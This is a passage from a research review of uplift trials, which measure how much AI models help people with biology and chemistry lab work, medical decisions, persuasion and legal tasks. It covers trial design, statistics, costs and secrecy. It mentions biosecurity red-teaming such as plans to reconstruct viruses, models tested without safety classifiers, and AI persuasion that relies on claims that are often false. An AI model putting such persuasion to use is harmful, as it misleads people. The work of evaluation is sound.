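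Contractors may have run studies that they can't publish. Signature Science (2026) says it designs tests of how much AI models help people with biological and chemical laboratory work, but it hasn't announced any findings. Paskov and colleagues interviewed the company's AI biosafety lead, Danielle LeSassier, for their study of uplift trials.

OpenAI has published a chemistry project in which an automated laboratory at the company Molecule.one ran 10,080 reactions to improve a method used in making medicines. OpenAI did not compare people with and without a model, so the project gives no estimate of uplift. It is still relevant because someone who can send work to such a laboratory needs much less hands-on lab skill.

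### How a safe chemistry trial could work

A chemistry trial could ask participants to make a harmless stand-in, with or without a model, and use instruments to measure the result. The stand-in could be a dye or a common painkiller that students already make in teaching laboratories. In a biology pilot at Los Alamos, Romero-Severson and colleagues already used mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass, to confirm that participants had made the right product. How well participants write wouldn't affect the measurements, so the trial would avoid the grading disputes that affect written plans.

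The two natural outcomes to measure are yield and purity. Yield is the amount of product as a share of the most that the starting materials could produce, and purity is the share of the sample that is the intended substance. Researchers need both because a heavier sample can contain less of the product. Suppose the starting materials could produce at most 10 grams. One participant hands in 8 grams that is 50% pure, and another hands in 5 grams that is 95% pure. The first sample contains 4 grams of the product and the second contains 4.75, so multiplying yield by purity gives corrected yields of 40% and 47.5%.

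A measured quantity also needs fewer participants than a pass-or-fail result. For 80% power at the usual significance threshold, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 15.7 × (standard deviation / difference to detect)²

*A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes a randomised trial planned to compare physicians' average scores. The researchers calculated that they needed 35 physicians per group to detect a difference of 16 points when scores have a standard deviation of 24, which matches the formula. They would have needed about 80 per group to detect the same improvement by counting how many physicians passed a mark that only one in ten could reach without the model. In chemistry, comparing averages would reduce the number of participants needed by less if many novices made no product, because the average would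 then depend on the few who succeeded.

Researchers should also measure the yield after each step, because the yields multiply. With a yield of 60% at each of three steps, the final yield is 22%. If a model raises the yield at each step to 70%, an improvement of a sixth, the final yield rises to 34%, an improvement of more than half. From the final yield alone, researchers couldn't tell whether the model had helped a little at every step or a lot at one.

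The trial should measure planning, obtaining materials and bench work separately, because a model could help with one and not another. In the planning stage, participants would choose a way to make the substance and write a procedure. Chemists who didn't know which arm each person was in would judge whether the procedure could work. For materials, participants would order from a mock catalogue that included unsuitable items, much as Hong and colleagues did with their laboratory inventory, and nobody would contact a real supplier. This would show whether people knew what to order, but not whether a real supplier would sell it to them.

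Before the bench stage, the researchers would give everyone the same tested procedure and the right materials, then randomly assign them again to work with or without a model. This would keep the two groups comparable at this stage, unlike those that reached virus production in the Active Site trial. A separate group would have to carry out its own plans from start to finish, because success rates for individual stages don't show how often one person would succeed at all of them. A chemist would check those plans for safety first, because a beginner can choose a hazardous way of making a harmless substance. The researchers would have to record any corrections the chemist made, or the corrections could hide the model's effect, as the expert's help may have done at Los Alamos.

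Gupta and colleagues propose a minimum and a maximum level of education and experience for people in these tests. In chemistry, the maximum would exclude people who had already made a similar substance in a university course. They also want developers to ask how often different users succeed when they follow a model's instructions. Researchers could measure this in a chemistry trial by counting the participants who reach a yield and purity set in advance.

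A harmless synthesis doesn't involve handling toxic substances or buying legally controlled ingredients. Success in making a teaching-laboratory dye with the best models therefore wouldn't show that novices could manage something harder and more hazardous. Failure would be more informative, because novices who couldn't make the dye would be very unlikely to manage the harder task.

### Medical advice for the public

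Medical trials can compare a person's decision with a known right answer. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether advice from software helps people without medical training decide how urgently they need care. In March 2024, 600 people in Germany each read a description of symptoms written by a real patient and chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and looking after themselves. They chose again after seeing advice from either ChatGPT or the symptom-assessment app Ada, assigned at random.

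| | Correct before advice | Correct after advice |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Ada | 53.2% | 64.5% |

Kopka and colleagues report an odds ratio of 2.52 for Ada, although the ratio calculated from the percentages in the table is about 1.6. The larger figure comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences between people and estimates the change in an individual's odds, which is usually greater than the change for the group.

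The researchers put a standard question to ChatGPT for each case and showed participants the answer, so poor questions from participants can't explain why ChatGPT failed to help. Either the advice wasn't accurate enough, or people didn't make good use of it. Limited accuracy may be much of the explanation. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), a review of 19 studies, found that language models alone made the right choice in 58% to 76% of cases and laypeople in 47% to 62%. These ranges overlap, and a model that is right in about 58% of cases has little to offer someone who is already right in about 62%.

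Even people who read Ada's advice were right only 64.5% of the time, although Ada itself had solved 19 of the 27 cases (70%). They had little at stake, since they earned about half a euro for four minutes' work and only six cents more for a correct final answer. Someone who was actually ill might read the advice more carefully and could also ask follow-up questions, which participants in this study couldn't do.

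### Trials with physicians

Physicians are better placed to judge medical advice, but they too leave much of a model's ability unused. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised study of 101 American physicians, carried out in April 2026 and added to a larger project on the safety of medical AI. Each physician wrote plans for six patient cases based on real questions that general doctors had sent to specialists. In a crossover design, they handled two cases without AI, two with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two with any resources they liked, in varying order.

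Specialists had already rated thousands of possible actions as appropriate or harmful. An automated grader used these ratings to measure precision, the share of a physician's recommendations that were appropriate, and recall, the share of appropriate actions that the physician included. Serious matters counted up to 24 times as much as mild ones. The final score, known as F1, combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

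A physician with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4 would score 0.53, below the two figures' simple average of 0.6, because the formula penalises plans that are accurate but leave a lot out.

Physicians scored significantly higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but still lower than many AI systems working alone. Some hardly used the chatbot, and when physicians did use it, they sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case. Those who sent more messages didn't score higher. In the transcripts, GPT-5.4 often made appropriate suggestions that the physician left out. Wu and colleagues calculate that adding everything it recommended to the physicians' plans would have produced higher scores than either the original plans or GPT-5.4's answers received.

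Part of this gap may come from the scoring. The grader was strict about omissions and could mark an action as missing when the physician had only implied it. A doctor may think it too obvious to write down that a patient should come back if symptoms get worse, whereas a chatbot usually includes it. OpenAI had the same concern about completeness scores in its GPT-4 study. But writing style seems unlikely to account for the whole gap, because the extra weight on serious omissions should reduce the problem and the physicians' instructions were almost identical to the models' prompt.

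Using more of a model's advice isn't always safer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone and then again after seeing an AI answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. No control group reconsidered the questions without AI, so this was not an uplift trial, and some of the improvement could have come from extra thought.

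The more useful result is about when physicians changed their minds. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians to judge whether each source supported the AI's answer, regardless of their own opinion of the answer.

| | No source seemed to support the AI | At least one source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong, AI was right: switched to the AI's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
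| Physician was right, AI was wrong: kept their own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

When the AI's sources seemed convincing, physicians made better decisions if the AI was right and much worse ones if it was wrong. The second row covers only 48 decisions. The study also didn't randomly assign convincing sources, so physicians who already doubted their first answer may have been more willing to see support for a different one. Even so, doctors answering questions in their own field gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a wrong one looked well supported.

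### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Participants were not told whether their partner was human.

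| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The estimates are precise because each group had about 1,000 conversations. The 95% interval for the AI's lead over the debaters is 3.1 to 6.1 points.

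In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the average donation was 21 pence higher after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 and 7 pence higher after one with a canvasser. In a follow-up survey in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. Neither effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months.

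These experiments compare AI with people, so they don't measure uplift directly. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting so that human persuaders couldn't use text from a chatbot. The lack of a direct measure matters less for persuasion than for laboratory work, because someone who wants to persuade strangers online can let the AI hold the whole conversation. Their uplift would then be roughly the AI's lead over them, or about 8 points for an ordinary person and 5 for an elite debater.

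The researchers tested whether people could learn from the AI. Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They then persuaded people by a further 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5), so the coaching may have had no effect. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's message length and speed, it no longer did better than the coached debaters.

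Much of the AI's lead seems to have come from the amount of information it could supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under the limits. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. False claims can still change people's minds, which is a good reason not to apply the result to biology or chemistry, where a false instruction can ruin an experiment.

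### Legal work

In trials of legal work, as in the written biology trials, participants produce documents for experts to grade. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, randomly assigned law students to do realistic tasks with or without GPT-4 and graded the work without knowing who had used GPT-4. The model made the students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently.

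Daniel Schwarcz and new colleagues then tested newer tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering*. According to LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI* (2025), 127 students from two law schools each did six tasks: two without AI, two with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, and two with Vincent AI, a legal tool that looks up sources before it answers. The researchers varied which student did which task with which tool, and graded the work for accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025). Students did better work with AI on four of the six tasks and were faster on nearly all of them.

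The gains in quality were clearer than in the GPT-4 trial. Better models are the most likely reason, but the students and tools also differed, so comparing the two trials doesn't isolate the model's effect. The newer trial needed fewer students because each did several tasks under different conditions. If all 127 finished, they produced about 254 pieces of work per condition, or about 42 per task in each condition. If each student had done only one task, the trial would have needed 762 students for the same amount of work.

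A newer trial looks at whether people learn when they use AI. In the randomised study, described in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, about 100 law students completed a sequence of tasks to test whether relying on AI weakens legal reasoning. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that AI improved overall performance by nearly 60%. Schwarcz, who also worked on this study, attributes the gain to a better understanding of the law. The 60% is a ratio of graded scores, so it is hard to compare across studies. Whether people learn is more relevant to biology, because a novice who has learned why a step works may be able to rescue a failed experiment, while one who has only copied instructions probably can't.

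### Which methods and results apply to misuse

Researchers who study written plans could borrow the crossover design from medicine and law. If half the variation in scores comes from stable differences between people, a crossover trial with two conditions needs about a quarter as many participants as one with separate groups. For example, it would need about 18 people instead of two groups of 35. The design suits a series of short, separate tasks but not eight weeks of laboratory training, where participants would carry their new skills into the next condition.

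The persuasion experiments also address a weakness in the study by Zhang and colleagues, where people without a model had little reason to keep trying. Hackenburg and colleagues paid most of their human persuaders partly by results and watched for signs of fatigue, so the AI's advantage is unlikely to be due to people giving up.

Medical researchers have also done more to identify the stage at which AI help fails. Wu and colleagues scored what physicians wrote, what GPT-5.4 had told them and what the two would have achieved together. Researchers could score the chat logs from a laboratory trial in the same way to separate the steps where the model gave bad advice from those where the participant ignored good advice.

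The gap between model and user seems likely to appear in misuse research too, since it has appeared among both novices answering biology questions and experienced physicians. Its size could be very different, because a physician who ignores a model's suggestion already has a plan, while a novice without one may follow its output whatever it is.

A developer who wants to know how much a model helps people with chemistry has to run a trial in chemistry, because effect sizes from trials in medicine, persuasion and law don't carry over. A 5-point shift in opinion or a better grade on a legal memo can't be converted into a change in the chance of completing a synthesis. Medical and legal graders give partial credit, while a single mistake can ruin a synthesis. Models may also refuse to help with dangerous work, which is rarely a problem for a doctor or a law student.

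## How expertise and choice of task change the result

Even within biology, one trial's estimate of uplift may not apply to other people or other tasks. Among novices, results range from a fivefold gain on written virology questions to no gain on the core laboratory sequence in the Active Site trial. People with more training might gain less because they already know much of what a model can tell them, or more because they are better at using it.

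### Why training can raise or lower uplift

A novice knows so little that almost any correct answer is useful. But novices often can't tell when an answer is wrong, while an expert can use the correct parts and ignore the rest. Novices also may not know what to ask next. Hong and colleagues suggest these difficulties as one reason why models helped their participants less than AI systems have helped trained researchers in recent demonstrations.

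Novices may also misjudge which kind of help matters. When Zhang and colleagues asked participants what was most useful about the models, 35% chose explanations of concepts and only 12% chose spotting errors. Yet access to models raised the share of responses in which participants corrected a major error by 37 percentage points. That figure is very uncertain (95% interval 6 to 67 points), and it comes from using a language model to assess participants' answers and notes.

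Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026), which draws on a feature in Nature, gives an example of experts catching an AI system's mistake and still getting a new idea from it. The biochemist Anna Pertl and her colleague Kalon Overholt used Co-Scientist, a Google system that generates hypotheses, to look for ways to attack a protein that drives many cancers. They first spent almost an hour correcting it because it had mistaken the target of the treatment for the drug. A beginner would probably have let it answer the wrong question. Overnight, it produced 108 strategies and rejected all but one, which the two specialists had never considered. When Pertl later added the time and budget limits of a PhD, Co-Scientist found no workable idea.

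Whether novices or experts gain more from a model can depend on how many steps the task has. Suppose a project needs ten steps in a row, and a model raises the chance of getting each one right by the amounts below. The rates are invented, and the calculation treats the steps as independent.

| | One step, without → with a model | Ten steps, without → with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 20% → 70% | almost 0% → 3% |
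| Person with some training | 60% → 85% | 0.6% → 20% |
| Expert | 90% → 95% | 35% → 60% |

The model raises the novice's chance of completing one step by 50 percentage points and the expert's by 5. For completing all ten steps, the expert gains 25 points and the novice about 3, although the novice's chance grows by a far larger factor because it was only about one in ten million without the model. Measured in percentage points, models will therefore tend to appear to help novices most in a short test, but can appear to help experts more in a long project, even with the same people and the same model.

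### What the published studies can compare

The biology studies so far cover several skill levels, but rarely on the same task. In one small study, *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, Esvelt (2025) asked biologists to predict what would happen if someone released an unfamiliar kind of bacterium, a question that was new even to specialists.

| Participants | Task | Result, without → with a model | How people got access |
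|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, Hong and colleagues | Core laboratory sequence | 6.6% → 5.2% | At random |
| Novices, Hong and colleagues | Cell culture | 55.3% → 68.8% | At random |
| Novices, Los Alamos pilot | Three-day laboratory procedure, first attempt | 1 of 5 → 3 of 5 | At random |
| Novices, Zhang and colleagues | Virology questions | 5.1% → 27.7% | Alternating |
| Novices, Anthropic's Opus 4 trial | Written plan | 25% → 63% | Separate groups |
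| Teams of mixed skill, RAND | Written plan, 9-point scale | 3.52 → 3.30 | Separate teams |
| Students, OpenAI's GPT-4 study | Written answers, 10-point scale | Gain of 0.25 | At random |
| PhD biologists, OpenAI's GPT-4 study | Written answers, 10-point scale | Gain of 0.88 | At random |
| PhD biologists, Anthropic's Mythos Preview trial | Written virology protocol | Significantly better | Separate groups |
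| Graduate-trained biologists, Esvelt | Predictions, 100-point scale | 43.5 → 28.5 | At random |

Where researchers assigned access to a model at random, the result is a fair but often very imprecise estimate of the model's effect on those people and that task. Comparisons between rows are weaker evidence. Researchers cannot randomly assign expertise, so any comparison of novices with experts could reflect other differences between the two groups.

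The next best design gives experts and novices the same tasks and the same model. OpenAI came closest in its GPT-4 study, but its experts and students used different versions of the model. Zhang and colleagues gave novices and experts the same questions, but the experts never used a model, so the study provides an expert baseline for judging novices but no estimate of expert uplift. Every other comparison by skill level is between separate studies with different models, tasks and graders, so the table doesn't show whether uplift rises or falls with training.

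### Studies that looked at skill directly

Hong and colleagues tested, for cell culture only, whether the effect of AI access varied with a novice's background. Allowing the effect to vary with biology experience (P = 0.27), experience with language models (P = 0.12) or nonverbal reasoning (P = 0.90) did not significantly improve the fit of their statistical model. Participants with higher reasoning scores were more likely to succeed, but by about the same amount in both arms.

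These tests could have missed large differences. About 84% of participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point survey of biology experience, so the trial mostly compared novices with slightly more experienced novices. The sample was also too small. If the researchers had split participants into two equal halves by experience, they would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the odds ratio in one half was more than six times that in the other.

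Esvelt's study included people with much more training. Twelve biologists had an hour to predict the consequences of a hypothetical "mirror" E. coli, a bacterium built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Ten used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the web, and two used only the web. Experts were about to publish a long report warning that such bacteria could be catastrophic. The report served as an answer key because the biologists did not know about it and it could not have been in the models' training data.

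The 15-point gap in favour of the web is almost worthless as an estimate of uplift, because the comparison group had only two people. When Esvelt, who co-wrote the report, questioned the models himself while trying not to give hints, Sonnet's summary scored 80 out of 100, compared with an average of 28.5 for the biologists using it. The biologists had mostly accepted Sonnet's first claim, that the bacteria could not grow. Esvelt kept asking the model for examples and asking it to reconsider, whether or not its answers were right.

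Esvelt's knowledge may have influenced his questions, and he admits that he was probably better at avoiding irrelevant tangents. But knowing the answer wasn't enough, because the smaller model Haiku 3.5 scored only 5 when he questioned it in the same way. He suggests that a model may first become useful to someone who already knows of a threat, then to an expert who doesn't, and finally to an unskilled person. One topic and one well-informed questioner are weak evidence for a general sequence. The study shows that a doctorate in biology doesn't make someone an expert on every biological task, and that trials need to report how closely participants' training matches the work.

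Anthropic saw a similar split in its tests of Mythos Preview. Every catastrophic plan written by PhD-level biologists with no background in weapons or defence had a critical flaw, while specialists working with the model consistently produced largely feasible plans. Anthropic says these specialists can work out credible plans without the model, so the result isn't evidence that they gained more from it. The median specialist rated the model's help at 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saved meaningful time. Several said it helped most in areas the user knew least about, but one warned that people may not notice errors outside their own field.

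Early workplace studies found that less skilled workers gained most, both in customer support (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) and in consulting (Dell'Acqua and colleagues). The tools in both studies are now several generations old, and the customer-support study followed a gradual rollout instead of assigning workers at random.

In a later randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave 573 consultants data-science problems that were outside their usual skills and that ChatGPT could not solve by itself. Consultants given ChatGPT and training in using it scored higher than the control group on three tasks, but lower than professional data scientists. Afterwards, they were no better at answering technical questions without ChatGPT, so they had apparently not learned the skills themselves.

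These workplace results fit the single-step column of the invented example better than the ten-step column, because consultants can get credit for a partly correct analysis and support agents can recover from one poor reply.

### Floors, ceilings and long sequences

A trial has a floor effect when a task is so hard that almost everyone fails, and a ceiling effect when it is so easy that almost everyone succeeds. In both cases, the trial can show little or no benefit even when the model is useful. The table below shows what happens if a model always doubles the odds of success. The last column gives the rough number of people needed in each arm for 80% power at the usual 0.05 threshold.

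| Success without a model | Success with a model | Gain in percentage points | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.9% | 1.9 | 1,200 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 4.5 | 510 |
| 20% | 33.3% | 13.3 | 170 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 130 |
| 80% | 88.9% | 8.9 | 260 |
| 95% | 97.4% | 2.4 | 960 |

In the Active Site trial, participants' results were near the lowest possible on the core sequence and close to the middle of the range on cell culture. Results in Anthropic's small 2024 laboratory pilot were near the highest possible.

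Graded scores can also have floor effects. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus using either the company's Beam model or Kimi K3, a competing model. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined score, so the rest of the group scored only about 10 in total. The comparison between the two models therefore depends heavily on which group that one person happened to join.

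Floor and ceiling effects also distort comparisons between novices and experts. If a task is nearly impossible for novices but routine for experts, neither group will show much uplift from AI. A task that is moderately difficult for only one group will make that group look more responsive to AI. To compare the groups, researchers need several tasks of different difficulty, or a score that leaves room for both to improve.

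Adding steps to a task pushes success rates towards zero. It can also hide real help from a model, because harm at one step can cancel gains at several others. Suppose a procedure has three steps and a novice has an 80% chance of passing each, or 51% for all three. A model raises the chance to 90% on two steps but gives poor advice on the third, lowering the chance there to 60%. The overall chance then drops to 49%. Something like this may have happened in the Active Site trial, where the group with model access was ahead at every step the researchers tracked except the last step of cloning.

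In the Active Site results, models seem to have helped more with cell culture, which is manual, than with choosing DNA fragments, which people can do on a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues had expected models to be especially useful for choosing fragments. For the models of 2025, whether the advice was correct may have mattered more than whether the step could be done on a computer.

So far, models have helped less with novel work than with established work. The clear gain with Mythos Preview came on a task involving a virus that other scientists had already made. Anthropic's graders saw no improvement over earlier models when the task was to devise a new catastrophic scenario. The specialists described the model as excellent at summarising literature but not consistently able to produce original ideas.

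The gap may depend on what kind of novelty the task requires. In a test by Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, Mythos Preview had to design RNA sequences from a small set of unpublished measurements. Its average performance would have placed it in the top quarter of the 57 people who had tried the same challenge, though below the best of them. The model worked alone, so the test doesn't measure how much it helps people, but the result suggests that models can do original work when they have data to learn from.

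### Whether to study novices or trained people

Researchers disagree about which group to study first. The best argument for starting with novices is that there are far more of them. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass death, the United States would have about 300 such people among 300 million residents, but only 0.2 among 200,000 biologists with PhDs. The biologists would need a success rate 1,500 times as high to pose the same total risk. Some biologists also already have the necessary knowledge and laboratory access, so a model would add little to what they could do.

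One reason to start with trained people is that they need less help. A model may enable a virologist to do harm by filling one gap in their knowledge, long before it can guide a beginner through a whole project. Developers who wait for novices to succeed in trials may therefore get the warning too late. Trained people have also been involved in past attacks. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in biology and chemistry, and a senior American biodefence researcher probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks.

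The risk a model adds through each group of would-be attackers is the number of people in the group multiplied by the increase in each one's chance of success. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, and an expert's from 10% to 20%. If there are 300 novices and an average of 0.2 experts, the novices add 0.027 expected successes and the experts add 0.020, so the two groups add similar amounts of risk. A trial with about 200 experts per arm would have a good chance of detecting the experts' improvement, but no realistic trial could detect the novices'.

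One weakness of the argument for an early warning from experts is that it assumes skill in using a model will continue to matter. If a model can plan and check a whole project by itself, novices and experts may gain much the same capability at the same time. Mythos Preview working alone already wrote virology protocols about as good as those by biologists using it. Experts also can't provide a warning on tasks they already do well, because they have no room to improve.

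People with some relevant training, such as biology graduates working just outside their specialty, seem the best group to add next. There are enough of them to recruit for a trial, and they are more likely than novices to succeed often enough for the trial to measure a change. A null result from them would also be more reassuring than one from novices, if the task was neither too hard nor too easy. Trials with novices would still be needed to find out how many more people could eventually pose a threat.

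### Crossover trials for experts

Experts vary far more in skill than novices do. A researcher with three years of practice and a professor with twenty may both count as experts, and a small trial could easily end up with more of the stronger ones in one arm. One proposal is to use the crossover design from the trials with physicians and law students. Each expert would do one task with a model and a matched task without it, so that their performance with the model is compared with their own performance without it. Half would start with the model.

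Having some people start with the model and others start without it lets researchers remove the effect of practice or tiredness. Let T be the effect of the model and P the change in everyone's score between the first task and the second due to practice or tiredness. For people who start without the model, the average change in score is T + P. For people who start with it, the average change is −T + P. Subtracting the second average from the first and halving the result gives T.

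This works only if using a model on the first task has no effect on the second. Suppose people who had the model first learn something that raises their later score by C. Their average change becomes −T + P + C, and the estimate becomes

T − C/2

If the model raises scores by 20 points and people carry over 10, the trial's estimate is 15. Carry-over can also be negative, which pushes the estimate up, because someone who has got used to a model may work less carefully without it.

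People don't reliably forget what they learned in the first task, so a break between tasks may not work as it does in a drug trial, where it lets the first drug leave the body. The consultants studied by Wiles and colleagues seem to have kept little technical knowledge, which suggests that this carry-over might sometimes be small. Experts could keep more, because they already understand the subject and can see why a new method works. Researchers can avoid the problem by analysing only each person's first task, but this leaves them with an ordinary two-group trial, without the benefit of comparing experts with themselves.

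The tasks also have to be similar in difficulty, but not so similar that solving one reveals the answer to the other. If one is harder, researchers can have half the participants do it with the model and half without, which balances the average difficulty between the two conditions. But if the model is good at one task and poor at the other, the average effect may still not describe either. With only two tasks, researchers also can't tell how far the effect would extend to a third.

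Tasks are especially difficult to match when the participants are specialists, because two tasks that are equally hard for a virologist may not be equally hard for a protein chemist. Grouping experts by field and years of experience would help, but it would leave fewer people in each group. Experts may also succeed at both tasks with or without a model. Researchers could then measure how long the work takes, since a model that saves a specialist weeks provides uplift even if it doesn't change the final result.

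## Why there are so few trials

Nobody has a complete count of uplift trials. The best available figures come from interviews that Paskov and colleagues held in July and August 2025, which covered 16 finished or ongoing studies. Six of the studies were on biology, and seven looked at worst-case misuse. The median study had 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. Nine studies were already published, four were under review, and researchers did not expect to publish the other three, for commercial or security reasons.

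### How the interviewers found the studies

Paskov and colleagues first searched Google Scholar for articles from January 2023 to June 2025 and found 106, ten of which compared people with and without access to a language model. The search would have missed many others because it looked for exact phrases such as "access to ChatGPT", but a broader search returned almost 4,000 results, too many to check. The team then expanded its pool of potential interviewees to include researchers its senior members knew of and staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Amazon, whose system cards mentioned uplift studies. It also asked each interviewee to suggest one or two more people.

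Paskov and colleagues contacted 53 people, 16 of whom agreed to an interview. Only one worked for an AI company, despite repeated attempts to reach others, and 14 worked for American institutions. The researchers think company staff did not take part because they could not disclose their work, not because they had none to discuss. If so, the true number of studies is higher, and the share that stays secret probably is too.

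The 16 interviewees had worked on more studies than they had time to discuss. Ten had worked on one study each, and at least one had worked on six. Together they must have taken part in studies at least 26 times, although some may have worked on the same study. However, later interviewees often suggested people who were already on the list, so the team had probably found most of the researchers it could reach.

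The interviews also included only people who had run a trial or were running one, so they left out anyone who had wanted to run one but couldn't, such as a team that never found money or staff. This limits how well the study can explain why trials are rare. Two of the authors worked on the Active Site trial and another on RAND's 2024 trial, which may have shaped the sample by making biosecurity researchers easier to find. The study was first published in March 2026 as a RAND working paper, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*. RAND says papers in that series may not have been peer reviewed.

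### Time and staff

A laboratory trial takes too long to inform the release of a particular model. Luca Righetti of METR writes that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. Participants in the Active Site trial spent eight weeks in the laboratory, and four new frontier models came out in that time. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, almost six months after the last session.

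This explains why developers don't run a laboratory trial before each release, but not why so few people run them at other times. It also doesn't explain the shortage of written trials, which can be much quicker. Anthropic, for example, gave its participants two to four days.

Trials are slow, which may also put off academics. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that reviewers ask why a study didn't test some other model. Researchers could rerun a benchmark on that model, but they would have to recruit new people to repeat a trial.

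Righetti writes that the Active Site trial took four people more than a year of full-time work. They had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethics approval and recruit 153 participants before the eight-week trial began. Three outside experts also judged which participants had attended enough sessions, a ten-person board advised on the design, and staff at six AI companies helped design or run the trial.

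These trials need people who know laboratory biology and people who know how to run experiments on humans. Twelve of the 16 studies covered in the interviews had subject specialists on the team, but only eight had social scientists. Experience is also scarce, since most interviewees had worked on only one study. Paskov and colleagues add that research teams keep reinventing methods because they have little shared infrastructure.

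### Money

Righetti argues that cost is less of an obstacle than people assume. He compares the Active Site trial with two biology benchmarks:

| | Cost | What it takes to test a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | About $0.4 million (estimate) | Running the questions again |
| Active Site trial | $1.9 million | New participants in both arms |
| LAB-Bench | $2.9 million | Running the questions again |

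The trial cost less than one of the two benchmarks and nearly five times as much as the other, but developers can reuse a benchmark on every new model for very little money. Righetti replies that models now beat most benchmarks within months, so the yearly costs are closer than they look.

He also writes that most of a trial's costs are fixed, and that giving recruited participants another model is straightforward. This is true if researchers only want to know what people can do with the best models available. To measure the effect of one particular model, they would need a separate group, or about 75 more people in a trial like Active Site's.

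Wages could be a large part of the cost. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, for a total of about 22,600 hours. Hong and colleagues don't give the hourly wage, but at the $28 that Zhang and colleagues paid for written tasks, wages would come to about $630,000, a third of the budget.

A trial large enough to settle the main question, with about 440 people in each arm, would cost much more. The total would be about $5 million if only wages grew with the number of participants, or about $11 million if all costs did, including laboratory space and equipment. A government or a large AI company could afford either, but a small non-profit would struggle. A trial with an easier main task would cost less.

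### Approval and recruitment

Active Site needed approval from an ethics board and a biosafety committee, and the ethics board also had to approve every later change to the protocol. Safety officers watched participants throughout. A separate advisory board considered the risks of publishing the results and authorised publication.

These reviews add work, but there is little evidence that they prevent trials. Paskov and colleagues identified nine challenges from their interviews, and none concerns ethics or biosafety approval, although a team that was refused permission would not have been interviewed. Active Site made approval easier by using low-risk materials and keeping the tasks separate. Approval could be a bigger obstacle for trials closer to real weapons work, which Righetti expects to need more oversight.

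Experts would be harder to recruit than novices. Active Site wanted 160 novices and got 153, mostly undergraduates who were free for four hours every weekday over a summer. Few working biologists could commit to that, and they would expect higher pay. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, the same number of hours would cost almost $2.3 million, more than the whole original trial. Anthropic has recruited PhD-level biologists for written trials, but only about ten per group and for 16 hours each.

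Cost has limited expert recruitment in other fields too. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a study of legal work had used law students because practising lawyers were too expensive. Researchers studying misuse can't recruit actual attackers, whatever their budget, so they have to use students or professionals, who may be less motivated and less willing to take risks.

### Secrecy and access to models

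Secrecy makes trials look rarer than they are. It also makes new ones harder to run, because teams can't learn from the mistakes of earlier teams that didn't publish their methods. One interviewee complained that system cards often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned something in detail.

Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed marking scheme for a weapons plan could help someone write a better plan. The number of participants and the time they had seem less likely to help an attacker, and withholding such details mostly protects the developer from criticism. Hong and colleagues published their analysis code, statistical plan and success criteria, which shows that a team can disclose a good deal about a biology trial when the tasks are low-risk. Outside researchers can also ask for publishing rights in their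 contracts with developers, as one interviewee recommended, but whether they get them depends on their bargaining power.

Developers also control access to their models. Active Site's participants had versions without safety classifiers, but a team using the public versions would measure the combined effect of the model and its safeguards. That measurement is useful for judging the product as sold, but less useful for estimating what an attacker could do after getting round the safeguards or stealing the model.

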